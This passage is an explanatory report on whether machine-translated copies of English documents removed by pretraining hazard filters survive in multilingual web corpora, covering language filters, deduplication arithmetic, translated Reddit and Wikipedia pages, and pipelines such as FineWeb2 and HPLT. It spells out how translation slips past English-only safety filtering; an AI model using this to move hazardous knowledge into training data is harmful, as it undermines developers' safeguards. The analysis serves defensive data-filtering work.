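# Machine-translated copies of removed English documents in web training corpora

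## What is a machine-translated copy of a removed document?

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the web. Some developers remove documents that contain dangerous technical knowledge, such as knowledge about biological or chemical weapons, before training. A *removed document* is an English document that a developer has removed for this reason. A *machine-translated copy* is a version of a document in another language that translation software produced with little or no human correction. If someone has put a machine-translated Spanish copy online, the developer can delete the English document and still train on the Spanish one.

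### From a web crawl to a training corpus

Web training corpora are built from pages collected by a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Many open corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes its crawls for free. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. About a third of the addresses in its August archive were new to the crawler, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), so the archives do include pages that recently appeared or moved.

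Developers then discard most of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every step. Its developers began with 104 archives and 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the prose from the page code, then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or repetition. A *language filter*, which keeps only pages in chosen languages, retained documents that contain English text, leaving 38.8 billion. Deduplication reduced the number to 12.8 billion by deleting exact copies, then to 9.8 billion by deleting *near-duplicates*, documents that differ from another only by small edits. Two classifiers (programs that learn from examples to sort text) labelled each document by topic and quality, and the training mix drew on about 3.15 billion of the web documents. Pipelines differ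 in order and detail, but when *CORTEX* (2026) compared its own with four well-known ones, C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, all five included deduplication.

A language filter doesn't check for hazardous content, and the pages it discards are often used to build other corpora. FineWeb, an English corpus, kept only pages that a language classifier was at least 65% confident were in English, which was about 40% of documents. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) started from the other 60% and built a corpus of 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages.

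One might hope that deduplication would catch a translation. It can't, for a reason that the arithmetic makes plain. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each document into overlapping runs of words and estimates what share of all their runs two documents have in common. With the settings that Penedo and colleagues used (runs of five words, 14 groups of 8 hash values), two documents with a share *s* in common become a candidate pair with probability

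1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This probability is about 77% at *s* = 0.75 and less than one in a billion at *s* = 0.05. An English page and its Spanish translation share almost no five-word sequences except in long names and reference lists, so *s* is close to zero. Penedo and colleagues also deduplicated each language separately, so their procedure would not have compared the two texts. The Spanish page is a *cross-lingual near-duplicate*, a document with nearly the same content in a different language. It belongs to the wider class of *semantic duplicates*, texts that are equivalent in content but share few words.

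### The hazard filter

A *hazard filter* removes training documents that contain dangerous technical knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the AI developer Anthropic. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team deleted those above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing yields 25%. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues first screened documents with a word list, which takes little compute, so most documents never reached their classifier.

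A filter's *recall* is the share of truly hazardous documents that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text. They tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of the corpus, and thorough removal damaged the biology they wanted to keep.

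Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Chen and colleagues report 0.94 for the classifier they chose and 0.96 for one that needs more compute. They tested both on synthetic documents, which were a model's answers to questions from two English question sets. When they added the higher-scoring classifier as a second stage on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered text did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering. A good score on synthetic documents evidently doesn't guarantee good filtering of ordinary English web pages, and translated pages are even less like the test documents. An *English hazard filter* is one whose word lists, training examples or tests are in English.

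It is hard to say how many developers run a hazard filter. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering for safety. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But "harmful content" can also mean other material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual content and personal data as its categories and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A corpus filtered this way has no removed documents in the sense used here.

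### Removal is not takedown

Removal takes a document out of one developer's private collection of text, while in a takedown the site owner or host deletes the page from the web. After a removal, the original usually stays online, in public crawl archives, and in other developers' corpora. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had not learned the removed material, could still use it when a prompt or a search tool supplied it.

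When publishers ask Common Crawl to delete their pages, it drops the addresses from later crawls and hides them in its public search tools, but leaves the archives it has already published unchanged, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Publishers dispute whether it has kept its promises to them. Search Engine Land reports a cease-and-desist letter from Digital Content Next, a trade group of large publishers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl denies that it lied to publishers. In its answer to a British consultation, it argued that any opt-outs should be applied by whoever trains on the data, not by the archive.

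That dispute is about copyright, but it shows that in practice these measures apply to one web address at a time. A translation has its own address, often on another site with another owner, so deleting the original from a corpus or from the web leaves the translation in place.

### Where the copies come from

Take as a harmless stand-in an English guide to pruning apple trees. Suppose, absurdly, that a developer has removed it.

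The simplest copy is one the site publishes itself. A garden centre, for example, publishes the guide in English and uses software to produce German and Spanish versions at parallel addresses. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, reports that 15% of all websites and 33.7% of the million most visited are multilingual, with an average of five and seven languages per multilingual site respectively. Some of these figures are estimates, and they include human translations, so they indicate only how common such copies could be.

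A small nursery might instead install a translation plug-in, which generates the guide in dozens of languages that nobody at the nursery reads. Crawlers collect many such pages. The team that built ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentence pairs from the web, told Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues that simple rules against common plug-ins remove most of the data it had scraped in less well-represented languages (*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, 2024).

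Content farms, sites that publish cheap articles for advertising revenue, are a third source. One of them could copy the pruning guide, translate it into twenty languages and post the results on domains with no link to the garden centre. Thompson and colleagues traced a sample of sentences that occur in many languages and found that the vast majority came from low-quality articles, apparently written in English and then translated in bulk. Such articles are quite different from technical documents, and how worried one should be depends heavily on which topics get translated.

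Readers can also make copies. For example, a member of a Polish gardening forum might paste the guide into a translation service and post the output in two halves, without naming the source. Such reposts would be hard to count.

Finally, dataset builders translate English corpora themselves. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) splits each English document into sentences, translates them one at a time and joins the results. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) extends bulk translation to 36 languages. If a Swahili version of the pruning guide was made this way, it may never have been on the web.

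### When does a copy matter?

A copy in some language affects a model only if five things all happen. Somebody translated the document and published the result (T). The crawler saved it (C). It was good enough, and in the right language, to be kept (K). The hazard filter missed it (M). And the model learned from it (L), in the sense that it now answers questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The probability of the whole chain is

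P(T) × P(C | T) × P(K | T, C) × P(M | T, C, K) × P(L | T, C, K, M)

where the bar means "given that". Here is the chain for 1,000 removed documents and one target language. **Every number in the table is invented.**

| Condition | Invented probability | Documents left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody published a machine translation | 0.20 | 200 |
| The crawler saved it | 0.50 | 100 |
| It passed the language and quality filters | 0.30 | 30 |
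| The hazard filter missed it | 0.80 | 24 |
| The model learned from it | 0.25 | 6 |

The product is 0.006. If the developer builds an English-only corpus and 1% of the crawled copies get past the language filter, the final figure drops from 6 to 0.2. If the corpus stays multilingual and a better hazard filter misses 20% of copies instead of 80%, the figure drops to 1.5. For a bulk-translated corpus, the calculation leaves out the crawl, and the first term depends on what the dataset builder chooses to translate.

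The conditions behind each bar, such as those of the crawl, are easy to neglect. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler revisits slow-changing pages less and less often, which makes it hard to say how much of a site the archive holds. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) propose estimating coverage from successive crawls in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*. But an average coverage figure may be too low for translated copies. Pages often link to their own versions in other languages, so Thompson and colleagues point out that a crawler which follows links may be more likely to find a translation of a page it already has than some other new page. It would then be more likely to find the garden centre's German page than the Polish forum post.

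The estimate likewise needs the hazard filter's miss rate on translations of removed documents that have already passed the quality filter, rather than its miss rate on Spanish pages in general. Those translations are probably the more fluent ones, which might be easier for a classifier with some Spanish to flag and easier for a model to learn from. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during training, notes that a missed document stays in ordinary training. Rathi and Radford add that a model may learn from only a few mislabelled examples. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French even though its English training documents held only scattered bits of it.

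The chance that a model learns at least one translated copy of a removed document depends on the number of languages and how correlated the copies are. With ten languages at 0.006 each, the expected number of learned copies per removed document is 0.06. If the languages were independent, the chance of at least one learned copy would be 5.8%. But a page translated into Spanish probably exists in French too, and a filter that misses one will tend to miss the other. If all ten succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.6%, the same as for a single language.

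Some removed documents are harmless, and so are any translations of them that stay in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, and their word list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase, much of which must be harmless biology.

### Missing a copy and finding one

A translated copy can be stopped by the English hazard filter or by a search that starts from the removed original. Whether the filter misses the copy and whether the search can find it are separate questions. The filter evaluates each document by itself, without information about whether an English original exists.

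Such a search needs a way to compare texts that share no words. The standard tool is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning. A multilingual embedding does this across languages. The developer computes one for the English pruning guide and one for each document in the corpus, then looks for the documents whose embeddings are closest to the guide's. Thompson and colleagues analysed data produced by this kind of matching, applied to single sentences from Common Crawl.

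A search for translated copies can be measured by its recall, the share of true copies it finds, and its precision, the share of its results that are true copies. Suppose the corpus contains 30 translated copies and the search returns 40 documents, 24 of which are true copies. Recall is then 80% and precision is 60%. Precision is harder to maintain than recall in a corpus of 5 billion documents. A search that wrongly matched one document in a million would return 5,000 false matches along with the 24 true copies, so its precision would be under 0.5%.

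The answers can differ. A filter that doesn't work in Polish may miss the forum post, while the search finds it easily. A hazardous page written in Polish from the start has no English original to search from, so only a filter can catch it. The search also requires that the English filter caught the original and that the developer kept the removed documents, or at least their embeddings, after deleting them from the corpus.

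## How much of the web is machine-translated, and how much of that is scientific text?

Nobody has measured what share of English scientific text has a machine translation that a crawler could save. The broadest evidence comes from Thompson and colleagues, who studied translated sentences in crawls that ended in February 2020. Machine translation was already widespread by then, and the sentences that appeared in the most languages were mostly light reading. Since then, Reddit has begun publishing machine translations of its pages, and machine translations have filled much of some small Wikipedia editions. The newer figures each cover one site or a few languages, and none covers scientific text separately.

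### Counting translated sentences

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from 32 Common Crawl archives by matching sentences with similar embeddings. Each pair covers two languages, so a sentence that exists in five languages turns up in several pairs. The team merged pairs that share a sentence into groups, so that each sentence is counted once. For example, if "hello" is paired with the Spanish "hola" and with the Portuguese "olá", the two pairs become one group of three sentences.

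The team worked through the sentence pairs from the most to the least confident match. If neither sentence had appeared before, the pair started a new group. If one had, the other joined its group. This reduced the 21.7 billion sentences in the pairs to 7.9 billion unique ones. They then dropped variants in the same language that differed mainly in punctuation or capital letters, which left 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups, across 90 languages.

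A sentence's *multi-way parallelism* is the size of its group, that is, the number of languages in which it appears on the web. Of the 6.4 billion sentences, 57.1% appeared in three or more languages.

For the 54 languages with the most text, the team could also compare the groups with the total number of unique sentences in the crawls. At least one translation was found for 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences. These percentages include human translations and count a sentence whether it is the original or the translation, so they don't measure how much of the text is machine-translated. The English figure estimates how often an English sentence had a counterpart in another language in the same crawls.

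### Why low quality points to machines

Web pages rarely state who or what translated them, so Thompson and colleagues measured translation quality instead. They used CometQE, a model trained on human ratings, to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight directions, such as English to German and Chinese to English. CometQE scores a translation against its source, without needing a correct translation for comparison. The table gives the average scores and some of their other results. The three topic columns show the share of English sentences that human annotators assigned to each topic.

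| Languages in which the sentence appears | Share of all translated sentences | Average quality score | Average length in English (characters) | Conversation and opinion | Beauty, fitness and health | Jobs and education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
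| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% | 6.4% | 5.0% |

Quality falls by 6.2 points from the top row to the bottom, and it falls in all eight directions. This suggests machine translation, because a publisher who pays translators for eight languages presumably thinks the text is worth the money. With software, each extra language costs almost nothing, so people use it on text that nobody would pay to translate, and the software of the time often produced poor output. The decline also held among sentences of similar length, so short sentences probably don't explain it. The tool that mined the pairs gives higher scores to machine output than to human translations, and it gave higher scores to sentences found in many languages, which also suggests that software translated them.

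The inference is much stronger for sentences in eight or more languages than for those in two, where a good human translation and a good machine translation would look alike. It also applies to averages, so it can't be used to identify any particular sentence as machine-translated. CometQE was trained on texts used in translation competitions and may be less accurate on ordinary web pages. And because the mining tool is more likely to select machine translations, they may make up a larger share of ccMatrix than they did of the web.

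For these reasons the paper gives no single percentage for the machine-translated share of the web. Thompson and colleagues' boldest claim is that a large part of all web text in languages with little text online is machine-translated. In the ten smallest languages of the collection, the average translated sentence appears in 8.6 languages, against 4.0 in the ten largest, so most translated text in the small languages is probably machine-made. The claim extends from translated text to all web text in those languages because so many of their sentences have a translation.

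A repeat of the study today might find a smaller drop in quality even if machine translation had become much more common, because much of the machine translation in those crawls came from older systems. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (2026) reports that Carol Bereuter, a medical translation specialist, told the BBC that current output sounds so natural that its errors are much harder to notice.

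### Does the finding extend to science?

Professional linguists sorted 10,000 random English sentences from the collection into 20 topics, none of which was science. A sentence about growing yeast might have been labelled health, food or education. The linguists used "other" or "cannot tell" for less than 1% of sentences, so any scientific sentences are spread across the remaining labels.

The growth of conversation and opinion from 22.5% to 40.1% suggests that people who translated in bulk favoured light material. The low-quality articles behind such sentences add little evidence for this, because Thompson and colleagues drew all 100 sentences they traced from that group and so had little chance of finding technical documents. The shares of the labels closest to science fell much less. Health stayed almost level, computers and electronics went from 3.7% to 3.5%, and jobs and education from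 6.6% to 5.0%.

Sentence length is slightly more reassuring. English sentences that appeared in eight or more languages averaged 60 characters, against 104 for those that appeared in two. Sentences in scientific papers are usually longer than 60 characters, so heavily translated text probably contains fewer of them. This is a guess based on style, though, and many protocol instructions are short.

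To get from these figures to a translation rate for scientific sentences, one would need the following:

P(translated | science) = P(science | translated) × P(translated) ÷ P(science)

Thompson and colleagues report that 9.4% of English sentences have a translation, but not what share of those sentences, or of all English sentences, is scientific. The linguists labelled only sentences that had a translation, so their labels don't show how common each topic is in English text as a whole. The missing shares greatly affect the estimate of how much scientific text has a translation. Suppose science accounted for 2% of translated English sentences. If it also accounted for 4% of all English sentences, 4.7% of scientific sentences would have a translation. If it accounted for 1%, the rate would be 18.8%. The published data are consistent with both of these hypothetical cases.

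Sentences are also not documents. A rate of 9.4% could mean that 9.4% of English documents had complete translations and the rest had none. It could equally mean that most documents contained a few stock sentences with a match somewhere, and that hardly any had a complete translation. If all documents were equally long and no sentence repeated, the share with a complete translation could be at most

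9.4% ÷ *r*

where *r* is the share of real translations that the mining found. If it found three quarters of them, the ceiling would be about 12.5%. The true share could be far below that, and a document in a heavily translated field could have much worse odds than the average.

### Newer measurements of the whole web

No comparable count of translated sentences covers crawls after February 2020. The volume of translation has grown since then. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month and supports nearly 250 languages, according to Realtid. Much of that text is presumably translated for private reading and never published on the web.

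The latest broad survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), measures AI text of every kind. It applied AI-text detectors to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives, from January 2019 to August 2026, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. It estimates that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 archive contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. An average archive in the study holds 1.59 billion pages with enough text to test. If 37.3% of those have no English, as in August 2026, and 17.0% of the pages with no English contain AI text, that is about 100 million pages.

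Some of these pages must be translations, but the study doesn't count them separately, so its figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on translated pages. Its definition covers pages translated by a language model but not those translated by older programs. Detectors also disagree about translations. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes 57 articles that an Italian editor had translated from French Wikipedia. One detector flagged them all as AI-generated, and another flagged none of them.

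To correct for detector errors, Visokay and colleagues estimated how often the detectors raise false alarms on pages from before 2022, when they assumed there was little AI text. Those pages included plenty of old machine translation. If a detector flagged this translation, that would have counted as a false alarm, and the correction would then have lowered the estimate for similar pages in later crawls.

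### Sites that translate their own pages

Content farms choose to translate what brings in advertising revenue. When a site translates its own pages by default, those can include technical pages. Reddit, the best-documented case, started with French in 2024 and later extended machine translation of posts and comments to more than 35 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI-powered translations now available on Reddit globally*. Each translation has its own address, ending in a language code, and a link back to the original.

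GSQi's *Reddit AI translations have scaled across languages and Google rankings are booming* (2025) found Reddit pages in up to 22 languages. A year later, in *Global Growth Gone Wild*, the search consultant Gabe found pages with up to 31 tags for versions aimed at different languages or countries. He also counted 5.2 million translated URLs in Google's results in Spain, 4.7 million in Germany, 4.5 million in France and 4.2 million in Brazil. For some countries, this was about twice the previous year's number.

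Whether these pages reach a training corpus depends on who is crawling. Reddit lets Google fetch the translated pages, but GSQi notes that anyone else who opens Reddit's robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch, sees a blanket ban. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* attributes Google's special position in search to an AI deal. Reddit also decided to block the Internet Archive from its discussion pages, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025). A public crawl that respects such bans will therefore contain few of the recent translations.

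A ban doesn't stop everyone. Reddit said it blocked the Internet Archive because AI companies had scraped Reddit's data from it. Translated pages have also reached at least one other company's search product. Peec (2026), a vendor of search data, analysed 64.77 million citations of Reddit by AI search tools between March and June 2026 and found that 5.71% pointed to machine-translated pages. The share was 40–73% for Google's AI search products outside English-speaking markets. For ChatGPT, it fell from 6.14% in April to 0.30% in early June. A citation shows that the company's systems could find the page, but doesn't show that the company trained on it.

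The scientific share of this text is unknown. GSQi's examples of translated pages are about a video game, the name Johan, a choice of school subjects and mouse traps, which fits the conversational pattern of the older crawls. But Reddit also has forums on laboratory work, and nothing in these reports suggests that it excludes them from translation.

Other sites now have less reason to avoid publishing machine-translated pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ranking Reddit AI Translated Pages Too Well* quotes Google's spam policy, which lists translating among the automated ways of producing masses of pages with little value. But when asked about Reddit, Google told Gabe that its policies don't strictly define AI-translated content as spam. Google also serves translated versions of other sites' pages from its own address. *Reddit Is Dead, Unseen by SEOs* (Yesilyurt, 2025) estimates that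 these receive 606 million visits a month from search. That figure doesn't show how many different documents Google has translated or whether any other crawler can save them.

### Wikipedia's smaller editions

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, its pages are open to crawlers, and developers of multilingual models treat it as core training data. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Judah also describes the Greenlandic edition in *Ranljivi jeziki so obsojeni na počasno smrt*, the Slovene version of that article. Nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles were written by people who didn't know Greenlandic, and a growing number were plainly machine-translated, including one that gave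 Canada's population as 41.

Volunteers' estimates are rough, and better ones are scarce. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) explains that translated text is hard to detect without human evaluators, especially in languages with little text online. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, gives a more systematic figure from a comparison of 20 Wikipedia editions, most of them in large languages. Bots or translation tools had made 13.3% of the 889 audited articles, and 41.5% of those in Swahili. Bots made an unknown share of these, and a bot can fill a template from a database without translating anything.

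Chen's sample includes scientific topics such as DNA, evolution and quantum mechanics, and the science articles were the most alike across languages. This doesn't show that they are translations, since two people who write independently about DNA will state many of the same facts. Malayalam Wikipedia is a clearer example of translation, with thousands of articles that came from other languages, according to Diff's *An AI bot for polishing Malayalam Wikipedia articles* (2026). One physics article credited a textbook to an author called "pulthakidi", the Malayalam word for a lawn, because software had translated the surname Lawn. Such errors remained for years because the sentences around them read well.

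Machine-translated science is online and open to crawlers, at least in encyclopedia articles. But these articles are usually overviews, and a developer is more likely to remove a document for details that an overview leaves out.

The translation programme with the best records is the Open Knowledge Association (OKA). It pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, mainly into English rather than from it, according to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026). In Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), its founder reports 10,000 published articles in three years. In a sample of 119 articles, OKA's translators had changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, so many of these articles have been corrected too much to count as machine-translated copies here. But the checking was uneven, and after repeated errors Wikipedia's editors ruled that any OKA translator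 with four warnings in six months would be blocked at the next problem. OKA's translations into English are at least in the language that English hazard filters were built for.

### Clones of question-and-answer sites

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects including programming, chemistry and biology. Its licence lets anyone copy and adapt the posts, even for profit, as long as they give credit and keep the same licence. Some owners of other websites machine-translate the posts and publish the results there.

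The developer arosh (2019) published *ublacklist-stackoverflow-translation*, a list of these clones' domains, so that people could hide them from Google's results. Nearly 950 users of the code-hosting site GitHub have starred the list, and arosh keeps a companion list for translated copies of GitHub pages. The Stack Exchange list was last changed in February 2023, so it is a poor guide to how many clones exist now. It also doesn't count languages, though the discussions it links to are mainly about translations into Japanese.

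The clones appeared in Google's results, so at least one major crawler could reach them. They also make the older topic figures less reassuring, because Stack Overflow answers are dense technical text and somebody still translated them in bulk. Most of the known cases involve programming. A site owner could translate the chemistry and biology posts in the same way, but the list doesn't show whether anyone has.

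### Journals, preprints and patents

Detailed laboratory methods appear mostly in journals. JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments with written articles, lists 14 languages in its website menu. The menu doesn't show whether software or people did the translating, or whether whole articles are translated. An older JoVE press release, *Bringing Scientific Research Beyond the English Speaking World*, describes a translation programme for its teaching videos that began with Chinese, French and Japanese.

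Crawlers can probably reach little of this. About 10% of JoVE's video articles are free or open, according to JoVE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and most of the rest require a subscription. Other publishers may differ, and there is no published survey of how many offer full translated articles to the public.

Preprints and patents have the same gap. A "translate" button on a preprint or patent site is weak evidence that crawlers have saved translated copies. If the service translates only when a reader asks and doesn't store the result at a fixed address, there may be no page to save.

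### What to assume for a scientific document

The previous section's chain of conditions began with an invented 20% chance that somebody had published a translation. No measured figure can replace it, and a single figure would hide large differences between kinds of document. A Reddit thread about a laboratory technique may well exist in French, but Common Crawl probably doesn't hold the French page. A popular programming answer could have a translated copy on a site that any crawler can fetch. A protocol available only to subscribers is less likely to have a public translation, unless somebody has copied it from behind the paywall.

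The translation rate for open-access methods papers is harder to judge. Any crawler can fetch the English original, and anyone can machine-translate it and post the result. A content farm has little reason to translate a specialist paper, but a site that translates everything it hosts would include it automatically. Nobody has published a search of a web crawl for translations of such papers, so a developer who wants the rate for its own removed documents would have to measure it.

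## Do web-crawled training corpora keep translated copies?

An English corpus drops nearly all machine-translated copies, because its language filter removes pages in other languages. A multilingual corpus collects those pages on purpose, and few of its usual steps could distinguish a translation from any other page. The garden centre's machine translation of the pruning guide into Spanish illustrates the difference.

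### The Spanish page in an English corpus

FineWeb's language filter drops pages that score below 0.65 for English. A page entirely in Spanish should score close to zero, so the filter drops it. DCLM and the web part of Olmo 3's training data are also English corpora, and their language filters drop such pages too.

Mixed-language pages can still get in. The score measures the classifier's confidence in one label for the whole page, not the share of the page in English, so a page with the English guide at the top and a shorter Spanish version underneath may pass whole. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of corpora from a European academic consortium, gives a rough idea of how common mixtures are. In a sample of English documents, 94% of the text segments were identified as English. Some of the other 6% are presumably short lines that the software mislabelled.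 The bilingual guide is also a fairly mild case, since an English hazard filter could still detect the English half.

A whole Spanish page can get in only if the classifier mislabels it. Fluent speakers read random samples of HPLT 3.0, between 50 and 1,000 documents per language, and the team estimated from their marks that 0–1% of its English documents are really in another language. This is the share of kept pages that don't belong. The chain of conditions needs the reverse, the share of foreign pages that the filter wrongly keeps. FineWeb kept about 40% of pages. If 1% of those had the wrong label, and every rejected page really was in another language, the share would be

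(0.01 × 0.40) ÷ (0.60 + 0.01 × 0.40) ≈ 0.7%

The invented chain's 1% error rate now looks like a reasonable upper guess. The calculation applies one corpus's error rate to another, so only the order of magnitude means much. It also averages over all languages. Classifiers mostly confuse a language with its close relatives, so the rate for Spanish should be lower, and the rate for an English-based pidgin could be much higher. Even a small error rate affects many documents, since 1% of HPLT 3.0's 18 billion English documents is 180 million.

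### The same page in a multilingual corpus

To build FineWeb2 from the pages that FineWeb had rejected, Penedo and colleagues labelled each page with a classifier called GlotLID, then set a separate confidence cut-off for each language:

cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The median and standard deviation are calculated from the scores of all pages with that label. Experiments with small models had shown that one cut-off doesn't suit every language. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8, and Swahili with one around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. Other corpora use a single cut-off for all languages. According to Penedo and colleagues, it was 0.7 for mC4 and 0.5 for CC-100. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) report 0.5 for HPLT v2, the release before HPLT 3.0, in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance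 Language Technologies (HPLT)*. A long page of ordinary Spanish should pass any of these cut-offs, but a Swahili copy is less likely to.

Quality filters come next. FineWeb2's rules check features such as repeated words, word length and line endings, and a page must contain at least two of the language's most common words. HPLT v2 drops pages under 500 characters and pages that score below 5 on a quality scale based partly on odd symbols and mixed languages. These rules would catch some of the garbled output of old translation software, but they don't target translations written in complete, punctuated sentences. The main text of the FineWeb2 paper describes no step that detects or removes machine translation.

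In small languages, the quality filters may favour machine-translated text. Penedo and colleagues set several of FineWeb2's filter thresholds using statistics from each language's Wikipedia, so where a small edition is full of machine translation, the thresholds are partly based on machine-translated text. Wikipedia also supplies much of the text in the corpus. In 70% of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to Wikipedia or the Bible.

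The people who read samples of HPLT 3.0 also marked "unnatural" text, a category that included search-engine keyword lists, boilerplate and very obvious machine translation. The 95% confidence interval for the share of documents marked unnatural was 24–30% for Czech, 10–21% for French, 5–10% for Spanish and 0–1% for Catalan. These figures are not rates of machine translation, because the category includes other kinds of text and would miss fluent translations. Judgments also varied between readers, and one Czech reader marked 34% of texts as unnatural while another marked 1%.

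### Deduplication stays inside each language

Like FineWeb2's developers, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) deduplicated their earlier MaLA corpus one language at a time. *EMMA-500* describes how they assembled the corpus from existing datasets in 939 languages and trained a model on 546 of them. They first divided the documents by language and writing system. Within each group, they used MinHash to remove documents that shared at least 70% of their five-word runs with another, then removed exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text. Because of the split by writing system, the software wouldn't even compare a Serbian article in Cyrillic with the same article in Latin letters.

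Even within Spanish, deduplication removes fewer copies than one might expect. Suppose that the garden centre and a content farm translated the guide with different software, and that the two versions agree on 90% of their words. If the disagreements fall at random, a run of five words matches with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the overlap between the two documents is

0.59 ÷ (2 − 0.59) ≈ 0.42

An overlap of 0.42 is well below the 0.7 threshold, which two Spanish translations would reach only if they agreed on about 96% of their words. With FineWeb2's settings, an overlap of 0.42 would make the two documents a candidate pair only about 1.3% of the time. The true overlap would be somewhat higher, because real disagreements tend to cluster in difficult sentences and leave more runs of words intact. Still, one English document could easily have several Spanish copies in the same corpus.

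Deduplication reduces reposts of a single translation to one document. But Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each surviving document had, and they recommend repeating some documents in training according to that number, up to ten times. In French, their quality filters removed pages with no copies and pages with very many copies at the highest rates, so pages with a moderate number of copies get the most repeats. These could include a translated guide that a handful of sites had reposted.

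### Rules that recognise translation plug-ins

A translation plug-in often leaves marks in the code of the pages it generates, such as a tag or attribute that contains its name. The HPLT v2 pipeline parses each page's code into a tree and discards pages with tags or attributes that indicate machine translation. It then extracts the prose from the remaining pages and identifies the language.

The rule has to run before text extraction, which removes the tags. A developer who starts from a text-only corpus would have to go back to the original crawl files to apply the rule. It also has to check for more than the plug-in's name, because the code of the nursery's English original can contain the same name, and a search for the name alone might delete that page.

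The best evidence that such rules remove much text is a remark from the ParaCrawl team, which Thompson and colleagues cite as a personal communication and which gives no figure. It concerns text that the team had already matched with a translation, in languages that have little text online but that popular translation systems support. The remark therefore doesn't show what share of all pages in those languages came from plug-ins, and it doesn't cover Spanish.

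Copies from other origins have no such marks. A content farm or the member of the Polish gardening forum can paste finished translations into ordinary pages, and the garden centre's own publishing system may store its Spanish version like any other page. Burchell and colleagues acknowledge that HPLT v2 removes machine-generated text only to a limited extent. They also ran a genre classifier that included a "machine translated" label, and 3.3% of the English documents received that label alone. These would be translations into English that the plug-in rule had missed. The classifier makes many mistakes, with an average F1 score of 77% on the languages it was trained on and 66% on others. The team kept the documents and published the labels, which a developer could use as a filter.

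### Translations found in a finished corpus

HPLT v2 also provides direct evidence that translated pages remain after all these steps. Burchell and colleagues searched the cleaned corpus for documents that match across languages, to build training data for translation software. They paired English with 50 other languages and matched about 74 million documents, 38.2 million of them in English. That is roughly 0.9% of the 4.4 billion English documents in HPLT v2.

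This figure includes human translations, and a match doesn't guarantee that the whole page was translated. It may also include some pages more than once, because the team deduplicated each crawl separately. But the team chose languages with small or medium amounts of text, so the figure probably omits many translations into the largest languages, and the plug-in rule had already removed other translations. In the larger language pairs, the most frequent phrases came from hotel pages and legal notices, so the rate could be quite different for scientific documents.

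### Which corpora could hold a removed document?

Developers risk keeping translated copies of removed documents if they run an English hazard filter on the English part of the data and then add other languages. This is a natural way to use FineWeb2, which contains no English and whose developers recommend combining it with FineWeb. HPLT 3.0 includes English documents and 11 billion documents in other languages in one release. The table compares what the developers of four multilingual corpora have published about the two steps that might remove a copy.

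| Corpus | Deduplication | Removal of machine-translated text |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | Across all crawls, within each language | No step in the paper's main text |
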